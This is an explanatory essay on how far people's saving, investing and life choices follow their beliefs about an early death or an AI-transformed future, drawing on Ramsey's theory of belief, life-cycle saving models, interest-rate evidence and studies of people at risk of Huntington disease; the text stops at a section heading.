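# How far people's actions follow their own beliefs about a transformed or shortened future

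## What it means for an action to follow a belief

People who say they expect an early death, a disaster or the end of the world sometimes go on saving, working and planning much as they did before, and sometimes make large changes, such as selling their house. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied when a belief about the future changes what people do. The question now also applies to AI, because some of the people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that it may soon remake human life or end it, and outsiders wonder whether they mean it.

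People can respond differently to the prospect of a shortened future. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Nate Soares has put nothing into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for about ten years. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. Huntington disease is a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that people at risk who had not taken the genetic test made decisions about saving, work and children as if they did not have the disease.

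An action is weaker evidence of a belief than it seems, and how weak depends partly on what sort of future the person has in mind. Soares may mean what he says, and the people at risk of Huntington disease may be fooling themselves, but their actions alone don't show either.

### Shortened and transformed futures

In a shortened future, life ends early, either for one person or for everyone. In a transformed future, people are still alive, but money, work or medicine no longer matter in the way they do now. Soares makes this distinction when he says he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy" but "an AI kills all humans guy".

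The distinction between a shortened and a transformed future matters for decisions such as saving for a pension. Someone who expects to die at fifty has no use for an income at seventy. Someone who expects to be alive at seventy, in a world where machines do nearly all the paid work, may need savings badly because wages will have gone, or may hardly need them because goods and services will be almost free. A belief in a transformed future can therefore be a reason to save more or to save less, so we can't tell what someone should do about retirement if we know only that they "expect AI to change everything".

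An ending can also be personal or shared. The philosopher Scheffler (2012) separates the two in *The Afterlife* with a thought experiment. Suppose you knew that you would live a normal life span, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. The asteroid would not affect you directly, yet Scheffler thinks many of your projects would lose their point. His main example is the search for a cure for cancer, which would lose its point because a cure may be a long way off and its value lies in helping many people over many years. Cancer researchers know they may die before a cure arrives, and they still work on it cheerfully. The prospect of everyone else's death would weaken their motivation, although the prospect of their own does not. Scheffler expects that people would also be less inclined to have children. Personal comfort and pleasure would suffer least, although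 he is not sure what would still be comforting.

These are conjectures about imaginary circumstances, and Scheffler concedes that nobody can verify them, but the logical point still holds. For a person who expects only their own early death, a will, a life insurance policy or a fund for a child's education makes as much sense as ever, and perhaps more. A person who expects everyone to die has nobody to leave the money to. So two people who both report a 50% chance of being dead in ten years can have reasons to act quite differently, depending on who else they expect to die. Huntington disease threatens a person's own life, while the catastrophe Soares expects would kill everyone, including him, whereas Scheffler's asteroid would not cut short the life of the person imagining it.

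### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

To tell whether people's actions follow their beliefs, we first need a way to measure how strong those beliefs are. The most influential proposal came from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey in his essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, much of philosophy, economics and psychology still measures degrees of belief in essentially the way he proposed.

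Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He rejected strength of feeling as the measure because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He applied a similar idea to animals, saying that a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them can in that sense believe the caterpillars are poisonous.

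To turn this into a measurement, Ramsey looked at choices between a sure thing and a gamble. Take a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella to work. She cares about three outcomes: a dry day with her hands free, a day with the umbrella (a nuisance to her, and the same nuisance in any weather), and a soaking. Suppose she values them at 10, 8 and 0. If she finds the decision a perfect toss-up, then the sure 8 must be worth exactly as much to her as the gamble between 10 and 0. Ramsey defined her degree of belief as a ratio of differences in value:

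belief in a dry day = (sure thing − losing) / (winning − losing) = (8 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.8

So she gives rain a 20% chance, whether or not she has ever thought of a number.

The figures 10, 8 and 0 are hard to obtain, because people don't have such numbers in mind. Ramsey derived them from choices as well. He began with a proposition whose truth the person does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. If she is indifferent between winning a prize on heads and winning it on tails, her degree of belief in heads is one half. An outcome that she finds exactly as good as a coin toss between two others must then lie halfway between them in value, and with enough comparisons of this kind an observer can build a scale. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius, so only ratios of differences appear in the formula. Ramsey went on to argue that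 degrees of belief defined in this way must obey the laws of probability if the person's preferences are consistent.

All of this assumes that people maximise expected utility: they weight the value of each outcome by how probable they think it is, and choose the option with the highest total. Ramsey admitted that the psychological theory behind this assumption was "now universally discarded". He thought it came fairly close to the truth in the cases that concerned him, and that no measurement could do without some fiction. Later philosophers have also objected to the experimenter he imagined, who has the power to offer choices between entire courses of the world. Anyone who came to believe in such a person would have to revise a good many other beliefs on the spot, so the act of measuring would disturb the thing measured. (A cold thermometer also disturbs the hot liquid, but only slightly.)

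Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of his theory in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript he wrote in 1929, and treated the probabilities as a consistency condition on the idea that people maximise expected utility. This claim is more modest and safer. On certain assumptions, a number that an observer works out from someone's conduct summarises that conduct, but it need not match anything the person would recognise as an opinion.

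### Why one action fits many beliefs

Outside a thought experiment, observers see a single choice, and almost never one made at the exact point of indifference. The woman with the umbrella hears a forecast of rain and leaves without it. If the values 10, 8 and 0 are right, she must think the chance of rain is below 20%. But if she does not much mind getting wet, and a soaking is worth 6 to her instead of 0, the balance point for a dry day is (8 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.5. Leaving the umbrella behind then shows only that she puts the chance of rain below 50%. A woman who thinks rain 40% likely and does not much mind it makes the same choice as one who thinks it 10% likely and would hate it. If she owns no umbrella, or has never carried one and did not think about it this morning, observers can infer almost nothing about her belief from the choice.

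An action depends on a person's beliefs, wants, means and habits together, so an observer must know or assume three of these to infer the fourth. For example, someone with an empty pension account may believe that catastrophe will come early, or may have a tight budget, a rich spouse or a dislike of paperwork.

Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004) shows how badly inferring people's motives from their actions alone can mislead researchers, even in a very simple setting. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses; after a refusal neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people want to be fair. Manski imagined six types of proposer. Each type cares either only about their own payoff or equally about both players' payoffs, and holds one of three beliefs about how likely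 the other player is to accept an offer of a given size. For a sum of 100 dollars, the best offers for the selfish types are 25, 50 and 50 dollars, and for the fair-minded types 50, 50 and about 67. Four of the six types offer an even split, so an observer who sees only that offer can't tell whether the proposer is fair-minded or is selfish and fears a refusal.

Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, so they only have to infer what people want. Manski considers this assumption often "implausible in the extreme", because ordinary people trying to learn a probability lack the same data as the economists who study them. Economists can't use the assumption for a one-off event such as human extinction, since nobody knows what the correct expectation is.

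Ramsey's method is also hard to apply to beliefs about death and catastrophe. It needs prizes that keep their value whether or not the uncertain event happens, but an early death or the end of the world changes what money is worth to a person. Economists call this state-dependent utility. For example, a person has no reason to buy a ticket that pays 1,000 dollars if humanity dies out next year, however likely they think extinction is, because nobody could spend the money. Someone who took the refusal at face value would conclude that the person thinks extinction is impossible.

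Retirement saving has the same structure in a less extreme form. The value someone places today on a dollar of savings depends on her chance of being alive to spend it, multiplied by how much she thinks a dollar will matter then. A person who gives herself an even chance of reaching seventy, and thinks money will matter as much then as it does now, places the same value on each dollar saved as a person who is sure of reaching seventy but thinks money will matter half as much. Given the same income and tastes, their pension statements would be identical, although the first expects a shortened future and the second a transformed one. A researcher could not separate the two factors from the statements alone, because a fall in one can be offset by a rise in the other.

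### Stated belief, revealed belief and the four steps

Manski concluded that economists should stop relying on choices alone and ask people for their probabilities. Survey researchers have increasingly done so since the early 1990s, with questions about losing a job, becoming a victim of crime, future income and the chance of dying. A stated belief is the probability a person reports when asked, where the answer has no consequences for them. Asking each of the two people with identical pension statements how likely she is to reach seventy would easily tell them apart.

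But the probability people state may not be the one they believe. They may give the figure their friends would approve of, a high one as a warning, or one they made up on the spot to satisfy the interviewer. Manski also considers it possible that many people hold no exact probability, and suggests letting them give a range.

A revealed belief is the probability that would make sense of what a person does, given assumptions about what that person wants and can do. Despite the name, it is an inference, and a wrong assumption about the person's wants or means will distort the estimate. One advantage it has over a stated belief is that the person has usually spent money or effort acting on it.

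When stated and revealed belief disagree, the stated belief may still be sincere and the revealed one mistaken. Suppose the woman tells a neighbour that there is a 70% chance of rain and then leaves without her umbrella. On the values 10, 8 and 0, her revealed belief is that the chance is under 20%. She may have repeated the forecast without taking it in. She may mind getting wet less than the observer supposed, in which case her stated belief was sincere and the calculation was wrong. Or she may have meant to take the umbrella and forgotten it.

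Those explanations place the failure at different points in a sequence of four steps, in which people are told something, believe all or part of it, make a plan and act. People may not believe what they are told because they distrust the source, misunderstand the message or prefer not to think about it. If they do believe it, they may not change their plans because they see nothing useful to do, or because the belief, properly thought through, gives little reason to do anything different. They may then fail to carry out a plan because they lack money or time, or because the old routine is easier. For each body of evidence, whether it concerns genetic tests, hurricane warnings or dated predictions of the end of the world, it is useful to find out which step fails.

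People can fail to do what they said they would and still be acting on their beliefs. If a hundred people each think they are slightly more likely than not to leave town if a storm comes, all of them will say yes when asked for a yes or a no. If they have judged their chances well, only about half will go. The mismatch arises because a yes-or-no answer leaves out their doubt, not because anyone lied or lost their nerve. People also learn things between making a plan and carrying it out, and a person who changes course because the storm has turned is still acting on what she believes.

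## How much a belief should change plans, and how much expectations usually do

To judge whether people act on a belief, an observer needs to know how much a consistent planner with that belief would change their behaviour. Economists have worked this out for saving, and the change is often smaller than one might guess. People tend to change their behaviour even less than that.

### Turning a probability into a yearly risk

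People usually state a risk over several years, as in "a 10% chance within ten years". Models of planning use the hazard, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the risk stays constant, a probability p over T years corresponds to a hazard of

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 10% chance within ten years is a hazard of about 1.05% a year, a 50% chance is about 6.9% and a 90% chance is about 23%. (The formula treats the risk as continuous, like compound interest. Counted once a year, the 6.9% becomes 6.7%.)

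The conversion matters because a ten-year figure leaves out most of a working life. Suppose a woman of thirty plans to retire at seventy and gives herself a 10% chance of dying in the next ten years. If the hazard stays at 1.05% a year, her chance of dying before she retires is 34%. If she thinks the danger will pass after that decade, perhaps because she expects AI to have gone either badly or well by then, her chance is 10%. She would give the same answer to a survey question about the next ten years in both cases, but she has more reason to save in the second.

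### The life-cycle rule

In the standard economic model of saving, people spread their spending over their lives to get the most out of it. The result is a rule for how fast spending should grow from year to year:

growth of spending = (r − ρ − h) / γ

Here r is the real interest rate, the return on safe savings after inflation. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the rate at which a person discounts next year's enjoyment merely because it comes later. The hazard is h, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as a person gets richer. A person with a high γ strongly prefers a steady standard of living to living very well for a time and then very poorly.

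The rule comes from asking whether she would gain by moving one dollar of spending from this year to next. She would have 1 + r dollars next year, but she might not be alive to spend them, and she cares a little less about next year. She should keep moving dollars as long as she gains. Each one leaves her less to spend this year and more next year, so the gain shrinks until it disappears, and the rule describes her spending at that point. The hazard appears beside impatience in the formula because both reduce what a future dollar is worth to her today.

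Suppose r is 2%, ρ is 1% and γ is 2. With no hazard, her spending should grow by 0.5% a year. A hazard of 1.05% brings that growth almost to zero, so after ten years she spends the same as at the start instead of 5% more, a difference that would be hard to notice in her bank statements. A hazard of 6.9% makes her spending fall by about 3% a year, so after ten years, if she is still alive, she spends a quarter less than at the start. This moves a good deal of her spending to earlier years, but without a sudden splurge.

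### What a shortened future should do to a pension

A simpler example shows how much she should save. Suppose a person earns 100 in her working life and nothing in retirement, and savings earn no interest. She reaches retirement with probability s. Her utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, which is the case where γ is 1. If she saves x, she wants to make ln(100 − x) + s × ln(x) as large as possible. At the best choice, the last dollar she spends now does her as much good as the last dollar she saves, allowing for the chance that she will never use it. This gives

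share saved = s / (1 + s)

If she is sure to reach retirement, she saves half of her income. With a 90% chance of reaching it she saves 47%, with a 50% chance 33%, and with a 10% chance 9%.

A 10% risk of dying before retirement should barely change how much someone saves for a pension. A woman who would otherwise save 50 saves 47, and a pay rise, a new baby or a leaking roof could easily change her savings by more than that. A colleague who worries aloud about a 10% chance of catastrophe and then pays into a pension as usual is not being inconsistent.

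People who expect transformative AI soon sometimes use a simpler rule of thumb: they estimate the chance that nothing transformative will happen before they retire, and save that fraction of what they would have saved otherwise. The rule is easy to remember, but it cuts saving too far. As people save less and spend more now, each extra dollar they spend does them less good, while each dollar left in the pension would do them more good if they turn out to need it. The table compares this rule with the fuller calculation, and adds a planner with a stronger preference for a steady standard of living (γ = 2).

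| Chance that she will need the money | Share saved, γ = 1 | Share saved, γ = 2 | Share saved under the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| 10% | 9% | 24% | 5% |

The planner with γ = 2 who thinks it 90% likely that she will never need a pension still saves about a quarter of her income, so to an outsider she would seem not to believe her own forecast.

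### Hedging, and futures in which money changes its value

She saves that much as a hedge, keeping plans that help her if her main expectation turns out wrong. If she saves and the catastrophe comes, she has given up some pleasures. If she saves nothing and it does not come, she will be destitute in old age. The second mistake is much worse, so even a small chance of making it deserves a lot of weight.

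People have much less reason to save for an unlikely retirement if someone else will support them in it. If a state pension will pay her 20 in retirement whatever she does, then with logarithmic utility she now saves 40 if she is sure to retire, 20 if she has an even chance, and nothing if her chance is 20% or lower. The model therefore predicts an empty retirement account, like Nate Soares's, for an American who can fall back on Social Security and thinks a normal old age unlikely but not impossible. This doesn't show that Soares reasoned this way.

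When a transformed future gives reasons both to save more and to save less, the two can cancel out. Suppose the planner expects to keep earning 40 from part-time work in later life, so she saves 30 now and has 70 to spend in each period. If she becomes sure that machines will take the part-time work and nothing else will change, she should save 50. If she becomes sure that machines will make everything she wants almost free, she should save close to nothing. If she gives each of these futures a 50% chance, she should save 33, which is close to her original 30 even though she is now certain that the ordinary future will not happen.

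Higher returns on capital could lead people to save more or less. If AI makes investments grow much faster, each dollar saved buys more later, but people also need to save fewer dollars to reach the same standard of living. With logarithmic utility and no later income, the two effects cancel exactly. Some people argue for saving more because who benefits from AI could depend on wealth. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which richer households will control more of the AI labour. Households in the model race to build up wealth before that labour arrives, which raises the one-year interest rate to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

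### Yes-or-no choices

People can adjust their saving by small amounts, but many decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to leave home before a storm. The benchmark for these choices is a threshold rule, under which a person should act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids. If bolting a house to its foundations costs 5,000 dollars and would prevent 100,000 dollars of damage in an earthquake, it is worth doing when the chance of an earthquake during the owner's time there is above 5%. The woman with the umbrella was using the same rule, with a threshold of 2/10, or 20%.

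If the threshold for strengthening a house against earthquakes is 5%, an owner who thinks an earthquake is 4% likely and one who thinks it impossible will both leave the house alone, while owners at 6% and 90% will both call the builder. Their actions show only which side of 5% they are on. A belief can therefore change a great deal without affecting what someone does, or change slightly and lead to a large action.

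The rule counts only the loss that acting avoids. A person who can do nothing to prevent or survive human extinction avoids no loss by acting, so protective measures aren't justified however likely she thinks extinction is. For someone who can affect the outcome, even slightly, whether to act depends largely on whose losses she counts. If a career in AI safety cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save about eight lives on average in a population of eight billion. The benefit to herself would be negligible, but the career might still be worth choosing if she cares about strangers.

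### How much expectations move ordinary decisions

The best evidence on how far people follow their expectations comes from investors, because researchers can see both what they expect and what they own. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) used a survey that the investment company Vanguard sent to its American clients every two months. Clients reported the return they expected from the American stock market over the next year, and the researchers matched these answers to anonymised records of their accounts. Clients completed 46,419 questionnaires between February 2017 and June 2020. The average respondent was 60 years old and held about 520,000 dollars with Vanguard.

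Clients who expected higher returns held more of their portfolios in shares, about 0.7 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of expected return. A client who expected 10% would typically hold about 3.5 points more in shares than one who expected 5%.

In Robert Merton's 1969 benchmark model of investing, the best share to hold in stocks is the expected return above the safe rate, divided by γ (the investor's risk aversion) times the variance of returns. If γ is 4 and the standard deviation of annual returns is 20 percentage points, one extra point of expected return should add about 6 points to the share in stocks. Giglio and colleagues describe the increase they found as an order of magnitude below the benchmark. This is an example of attenuation, in which behaviour moves with a belief in the right direction but by less than the benchmark predicts.

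Part of the gap seems to arise because many people revise their views but leave their accounts alone until something else prompts them to log in. A change in a client's expectations barely predicted when she would trade, but once she did trade, her expectations helped to explain whether she bought or sold, and how much. Giglio and colleagues estimate that a client who holds a tax-advantaged account, watches it closely, trades often and feels confident in her views responds about three times as strongly as the average, which is close to the benchmark. Only 2.5% to 4% of clients replied when Vanguard first contacted them, and they were richer and traded more often than those who did not reply. Because richer clients and frequent traders respond more strongly, the average investor probably responds even less than the average client surveyed.

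Inertia can't be the whole explanation, because people also under-react when acting is easy. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber, Ryan Oprea and Jeffrey Yang ran more than thirty experiments for their 2024 paper *Behavioral Attenuation*, on tasks that included saving, investing, forecasting and setting a level of effort. In each one they varied a number that ought to matter, such as the return on an investment, and measured how much participants' decisions changed in response. They also asked how sure participants were that their decision was the best one. In 93% of the experiments, the less sure people were, the less their decisions responded. Where the task had a correct answer, people always responded less than they should have. People who find a problem hard seem to stay close to a middle choice, and planning for a world transformed by AI is harder than anything in those experiments.

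Expected survival is closer to the subject of a shortened future. In 2004, Michael Hurd, James Smith and Julie Zissimopoulos studied how it relates to when people claim Social Security. They used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that asks older Americans for their chances of living to particular ages. Americans can claim from the age of 62, but claiming early lowers the monthly payment. For a person whose full pension age was 65, claiming at 62 cut the payment by a fifth. Ignoring interest, she had to live to about 77 to gain from waiting until 65, so someone who expects to die young should claim at 62.

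People who gave themselves a very low chance of survival retired and claimed Social Security earlier than others, but the effects were not large. Most workers claimed as soon as they could, however long they expected to live. Claiming at 62 is therefore weak evidence that someone expects to die early, since people who expect to reach 95 do it too.

In their 2019 paper *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that young people underestimate their chances of surviving and old people overestimate them. When they put these beliefs into a life-cycle model in place of the official mortality tables, the young saved 26% less and retirees ran down their wealth 27% more slowly. Those figures describe what people would do if they acted fully on their beliefs. In the observed data, gloomier views of survival are correlated with lower saving, even after the researchers account for attitudes to risk,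 cognitive ability and social background.

A correlation of this kind could arise because sick or poor people both expect to die early and have little to save. Some studies avoid this problem by using outside events that changed people's life expectancy, and *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) brings several of them together. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy reached some places earlier than others, and people saved more and spent more on education where it had arrived. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each additional year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3%. These cases do not isolate the effect of belief, because better health may have raised saving and schooling directly, for example by allowing people to work more. An experiment in Malawi comes closer to doing so. Researchers corrected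 people's overly pessimistic views about survival by giving them accurate information, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

### Whether the weak slopes are only noise

People may act on their beliefs perfectly well, and surveys may measure those beliefs badly. A respondent who answers "50%" may mean an even chance or may have no idea. Random errors like this weaken the measured relationship between beliefs and actions. If half of the variation in people's answers is noise, the estimated slope will be half the true one, even if every respondent acts exactly on what she believes.

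Giglio and colleagues tested this with two measures of the same belief, using a statistical technique that keeps the errors in one from carrying over into the other. The slope rose from about 0.7 to about 1.2. On that estimate, noise accounts for roughly two fifths of the variation in the answers, but 1.2 is still only about a fifth of the 6 points in the benchmark example. Experiments by Enke and his colleagues support the same conclusion. The experimenters set the numbers that participants responded to, so a badly measured belief can't explain the weak response.

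The benchmark may also be wrong for some people, because selling shares can trigger taxes and a client may have other savings that Vanguard can't see. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a fivefold gap, though together with noise they account for part of it.

Attenuation makes it harder to infer beliefs from behaviour. Suppose the planner who should save 33 instead of 50, because she thinks her chance of reaching retirement is 50%, makes only a fifth of that adjustment and saves about 47. An observer who assumes that she follows the benchmark would infer from the 47 that she puts her chance of reaching retirement at 88%. She would seem to believe in a 12% risk of not reaching it, although she sincerely believes the risk is 50%. Nobody knows whether the ratio of one fifth carries over from portfolios to catastrophes, but risk beliefs inferred this way surely need some upward correction.

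### What interest rates should show

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy, and some economists think it offers a test of whether investors expect transformative AI. When one person wants to save less, she just does it. When everyone wants to save less, borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to persuade people to lend. Turning the life-cycle rule around gives the rate at which people are content with the growth in spending that the economy provides:

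r = ρ + h + γ × g

where g is the growth rate of spending per person and h is now the hazard of everyone dying. Without the hazard, economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who proposed measuring belief by action.

Chow and colleagues point out that expecting AI to cause either very fast growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, or to die soon. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%. The hazard rate of extinction is added directly to the interest rate, so a widespread belief in a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would raise it by 6.9 percentage points. A 10% chance would raise it by about one point.

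Stock prices are a much worse guide. Extinction would make shares worthless. Fast growth would raise profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, so the overall effect on prices could go either way.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online forum post, real interest rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

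The argument depends on a link between growth and interest rates that earlier research had struggled to find. Chow and colleagues looked for it using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters covering up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast for a country by one point, its real interest rate rose by about half a point on average. If that slope held for growth of 30%, the rate would rise by about 15 points, but no country has come close to growing that fast, and the slope might be different there. In most of their comparisons of changes, expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the movement in rates.

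Real rates have climbed since then. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 2 December 2026 it was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The thirty-year real rate was about 2.95% in late September, which Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, calls a generational rarity. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that most of the rise in nominal ten-year rates between February and September came from real rates, not expected inflation.

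These rates are far below 31%. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a March podcast interview, Halperin said the thirty-year rate, then 2.75%, was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He takes this as evidence that investors do not expect 30% growth soon, but says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5%.

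Under the formula, if impatience and ordinary growth account for 2 points of today's real rate of about 2.9%, the remaining 0.9 points could reflect a 9% chance of extinction within ten years, but they could equally reflect government borrowing or compensation for the risk of holding long bonds. If the argument is right, present rates are evidence against a widespread belief in a 50% chance of extinction within a decade, but they can't show whether people believe the chance is 10% or zero.

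Whether AI has contributed to the recent rise is disputed. A Reuters columnist reported a growing consensus that spending on data centres, which Goldman Sachs puts at 7.6 trillion dollars over five years, will push up the underlying rate. That would not show that households expect a transformation, because firms that borrow to build data centres can raise interest rates even if no saver has changed her plans. Economists in the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* think the net effect so far is close to zero, because AI projects have drawn money away from other investment, such as housing.

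To isolate the effect, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined yields on American government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, impressive new models should have raised yields. Yields fell instead, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, brought forward their predicted date for general AI.

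With so few releases, the result might be chance. Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with thousands of sets of random dates, and adjusted for having tested many bonds at once. If AI news had no effect, a result this strong would occur about 4% of the time for the three weeks either side of a release, and 13% of the time for the six weeks either side. The 13% figure is too high to rule out chance.

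Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, reached a similar result with a different measure. They estimated the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, which has risen about one percentage point since 2020. In the three-day windows around AI releases, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise and central bank news explained none, so they consider the rise a puzzle.

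Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if the formula is taken literally, these falls mean an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to see why better AI models would make investors expect slower growth or think extinction less likely. A model that turned out safer or more ordinary than people had feared might have that effect.

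Other explanations drop the assumption that one typical saver sets the rate. In Caleb Maresca's more recent model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. The g in the formula is then the growth that bondholders expect for themselves, which may be negative even in a booming economy. Another reading, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that tax revenue rises slightly faster than the economy, so good news about AI makes government debt safer and investors accept a lower return on it. However, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of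 closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

Growth may also reduce the value of an extra dollar by less than the formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point: if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may remain valuable however rich people become, and they would have no reason to save less. Expecting abundance would then not raise interest rates, but expecting extinction still would.

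Investors may not think about extinction at all. In September 2026, after employees of the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, Peck asked analysts whether investors cared (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). An analyst at the ratings agency S&P said no, and that the question did not come up in meetings. Others thought the warnings were good for AI companies, since governments and firms would have to spend money on defending themselves. These few remarks were about company shares rather than government bonds, but they fit the Vanguard survey's findings about attention. Giglio and colleagues warn that when investors act only weakly on their beliefs, changes in those beliefs may affect prices less than standard models predict. Low interest rates could then mean either that investors think transformative AI is unlikely, or that those who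 think it likely have hardly changed what they buy.

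## Learning one's genetic risk

Nobody can say what return the Vanguard clients should have expected from the stock market, so it is hard to tell whether their beliefs were reasonable. Beliefs about genetic disease are easier to judge, because doctors know the odds in a family and a blood test can show who inherited the faulty gene. Chance decides which of two sisters inherits it, so if they live differently after learning their results, the results are the likely reason.

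Huntington disease suits this kind of comparison best. On average, half the children of an affected parent inherit the gene, and everyone who inherits it falls ill unless they die of something else first. Symptoms usually start between the ages of 30 and 50, with uncontrolled movements, failing memory and changes of mood, and death follows about twenty years later. A test has existed since 1993, and its result is certain either way. When researchers collected the evidence on how people at risk behave, no treatment could cure or slow the disease. A bad result gave a carrier no medical options, but she could use it to decide whether to study, marry, have children, buy insurance or stop work early.

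### Refusing the test

The PHAROS study (Prospective Huntington At Risk Observational Study) followed 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada from 1999 to 2010. All had an affected parent or other close relative, and all had chosen not to take the test before they joined. About every nine months they filled in questionnaires and had a neurological examination. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to carry the gene, and the examiner separately judged how likely they were to have the disease. They also reported events such as marriages, pregnancies and retirement.

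Oster and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of participants at risk of Huntington's disease took the genetic test over roughly ten years. The test cost $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with the consultations most clinics require. When asked for important reasons not to test, 20% of participants cited money and 8% cited time, while 60% said they preferred to live with the uncertainty. Canadians had less reason than Americans to fear losing their insurance after a bad result, but only about 7% of them took the test before they had symptoms, compared with 5% of Americans.

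Many people took the test once symptoms had made the answer obvious. In another study of families with Huntington's disease, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to take it, perhaps because proof makes a disability claim easier. This suggests that people at risk had been avoiding the news, since the test cost the same and required the same blood draw before symptoms as after.

People avoid other medical results too. Oster and colleagues cite a study of a gene that raises the risk of breast cancer. In that study, 40% of people who had given blood did not ask for their results, even though they were already at a counselling session and the results were free. In Malawi, the economist Rebecca Thornton offered people money to collect their HIV results, and about 20% still did not.

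### What the untested believed

PHAROS participants with slight signs of Huntington disease put their risk at about 40% on average, when the real figure was around 50%. As the signs grew stronger, the real risk climbed towards 100%, but reported risk rose by only about 0.09 points for each additional point of real risk. When the examiner was more than 99% certain that participants had the disease, they put their own chance at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance.

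Participants who failed to revise their estimates weren't necessarily in denial, because the examiners never shared their judgement with them. Early signs are easy to miss, and many people without the gene show some clumsiness when a neurologist looks for it. Some participants must not have known that their odds had changed. Others probably noticed something, because the chance of taking the test before the next visit was 1.5% among people with no signs and 4.6% among those with the strongest signs. It isn't possible to tell from the answers how many overlooked the signs and how many preferred not to think about them. Confusion caused by the disease is an unlikely explanation, since people with mild signs also failed to revise their estimates.

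### How the untested behaved

As a benchmark, Oster and colleagues compared participants who were sure, from a test or clear symptoms, whether they carried the gene. Those who were sure they carried it retired at more than twice the rate of those who were sure they did not. In any given year they were also more likely to marry, to be expecting a child and to report a major change in their finances or leisure. Someone who expects to be ill at 45 has a reason to marry and have children sooner. The two groups did not differ in how often they divorced, changed jobs or changed their churchgoing.

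Across the five behaviours that differed, people sure they were carriers were 11 percentage points more likely than non-carriers to do each one in a given year. Untested people with no signs behaved almost exactly like people who knew they were free of the gene. Untested people with the strongest signs had an actual risk of about 98% but were only 2.3 points more likely than non-carriers to do each one, about a fifth of the gap for people sure they were carriers.

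These groups are small. The margin of error around the 2.3 points runs from about -2 to 6.6 points, so the people with the strongest signs may not have changed their behavior at all, or may have changed it more than half as much as the carriers did. The finding for people without signs is firmer. If a risk of 40% or 50% had changed their behavior about half as much as certainty changed the carriers' behavior, the effect would almost surely have appeared in the data. Volunteers for a study of untested people may also be unusual. Two thirds of them were women, and on average they had almost three years of education beyond high school.

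### A model of chosen beliefs

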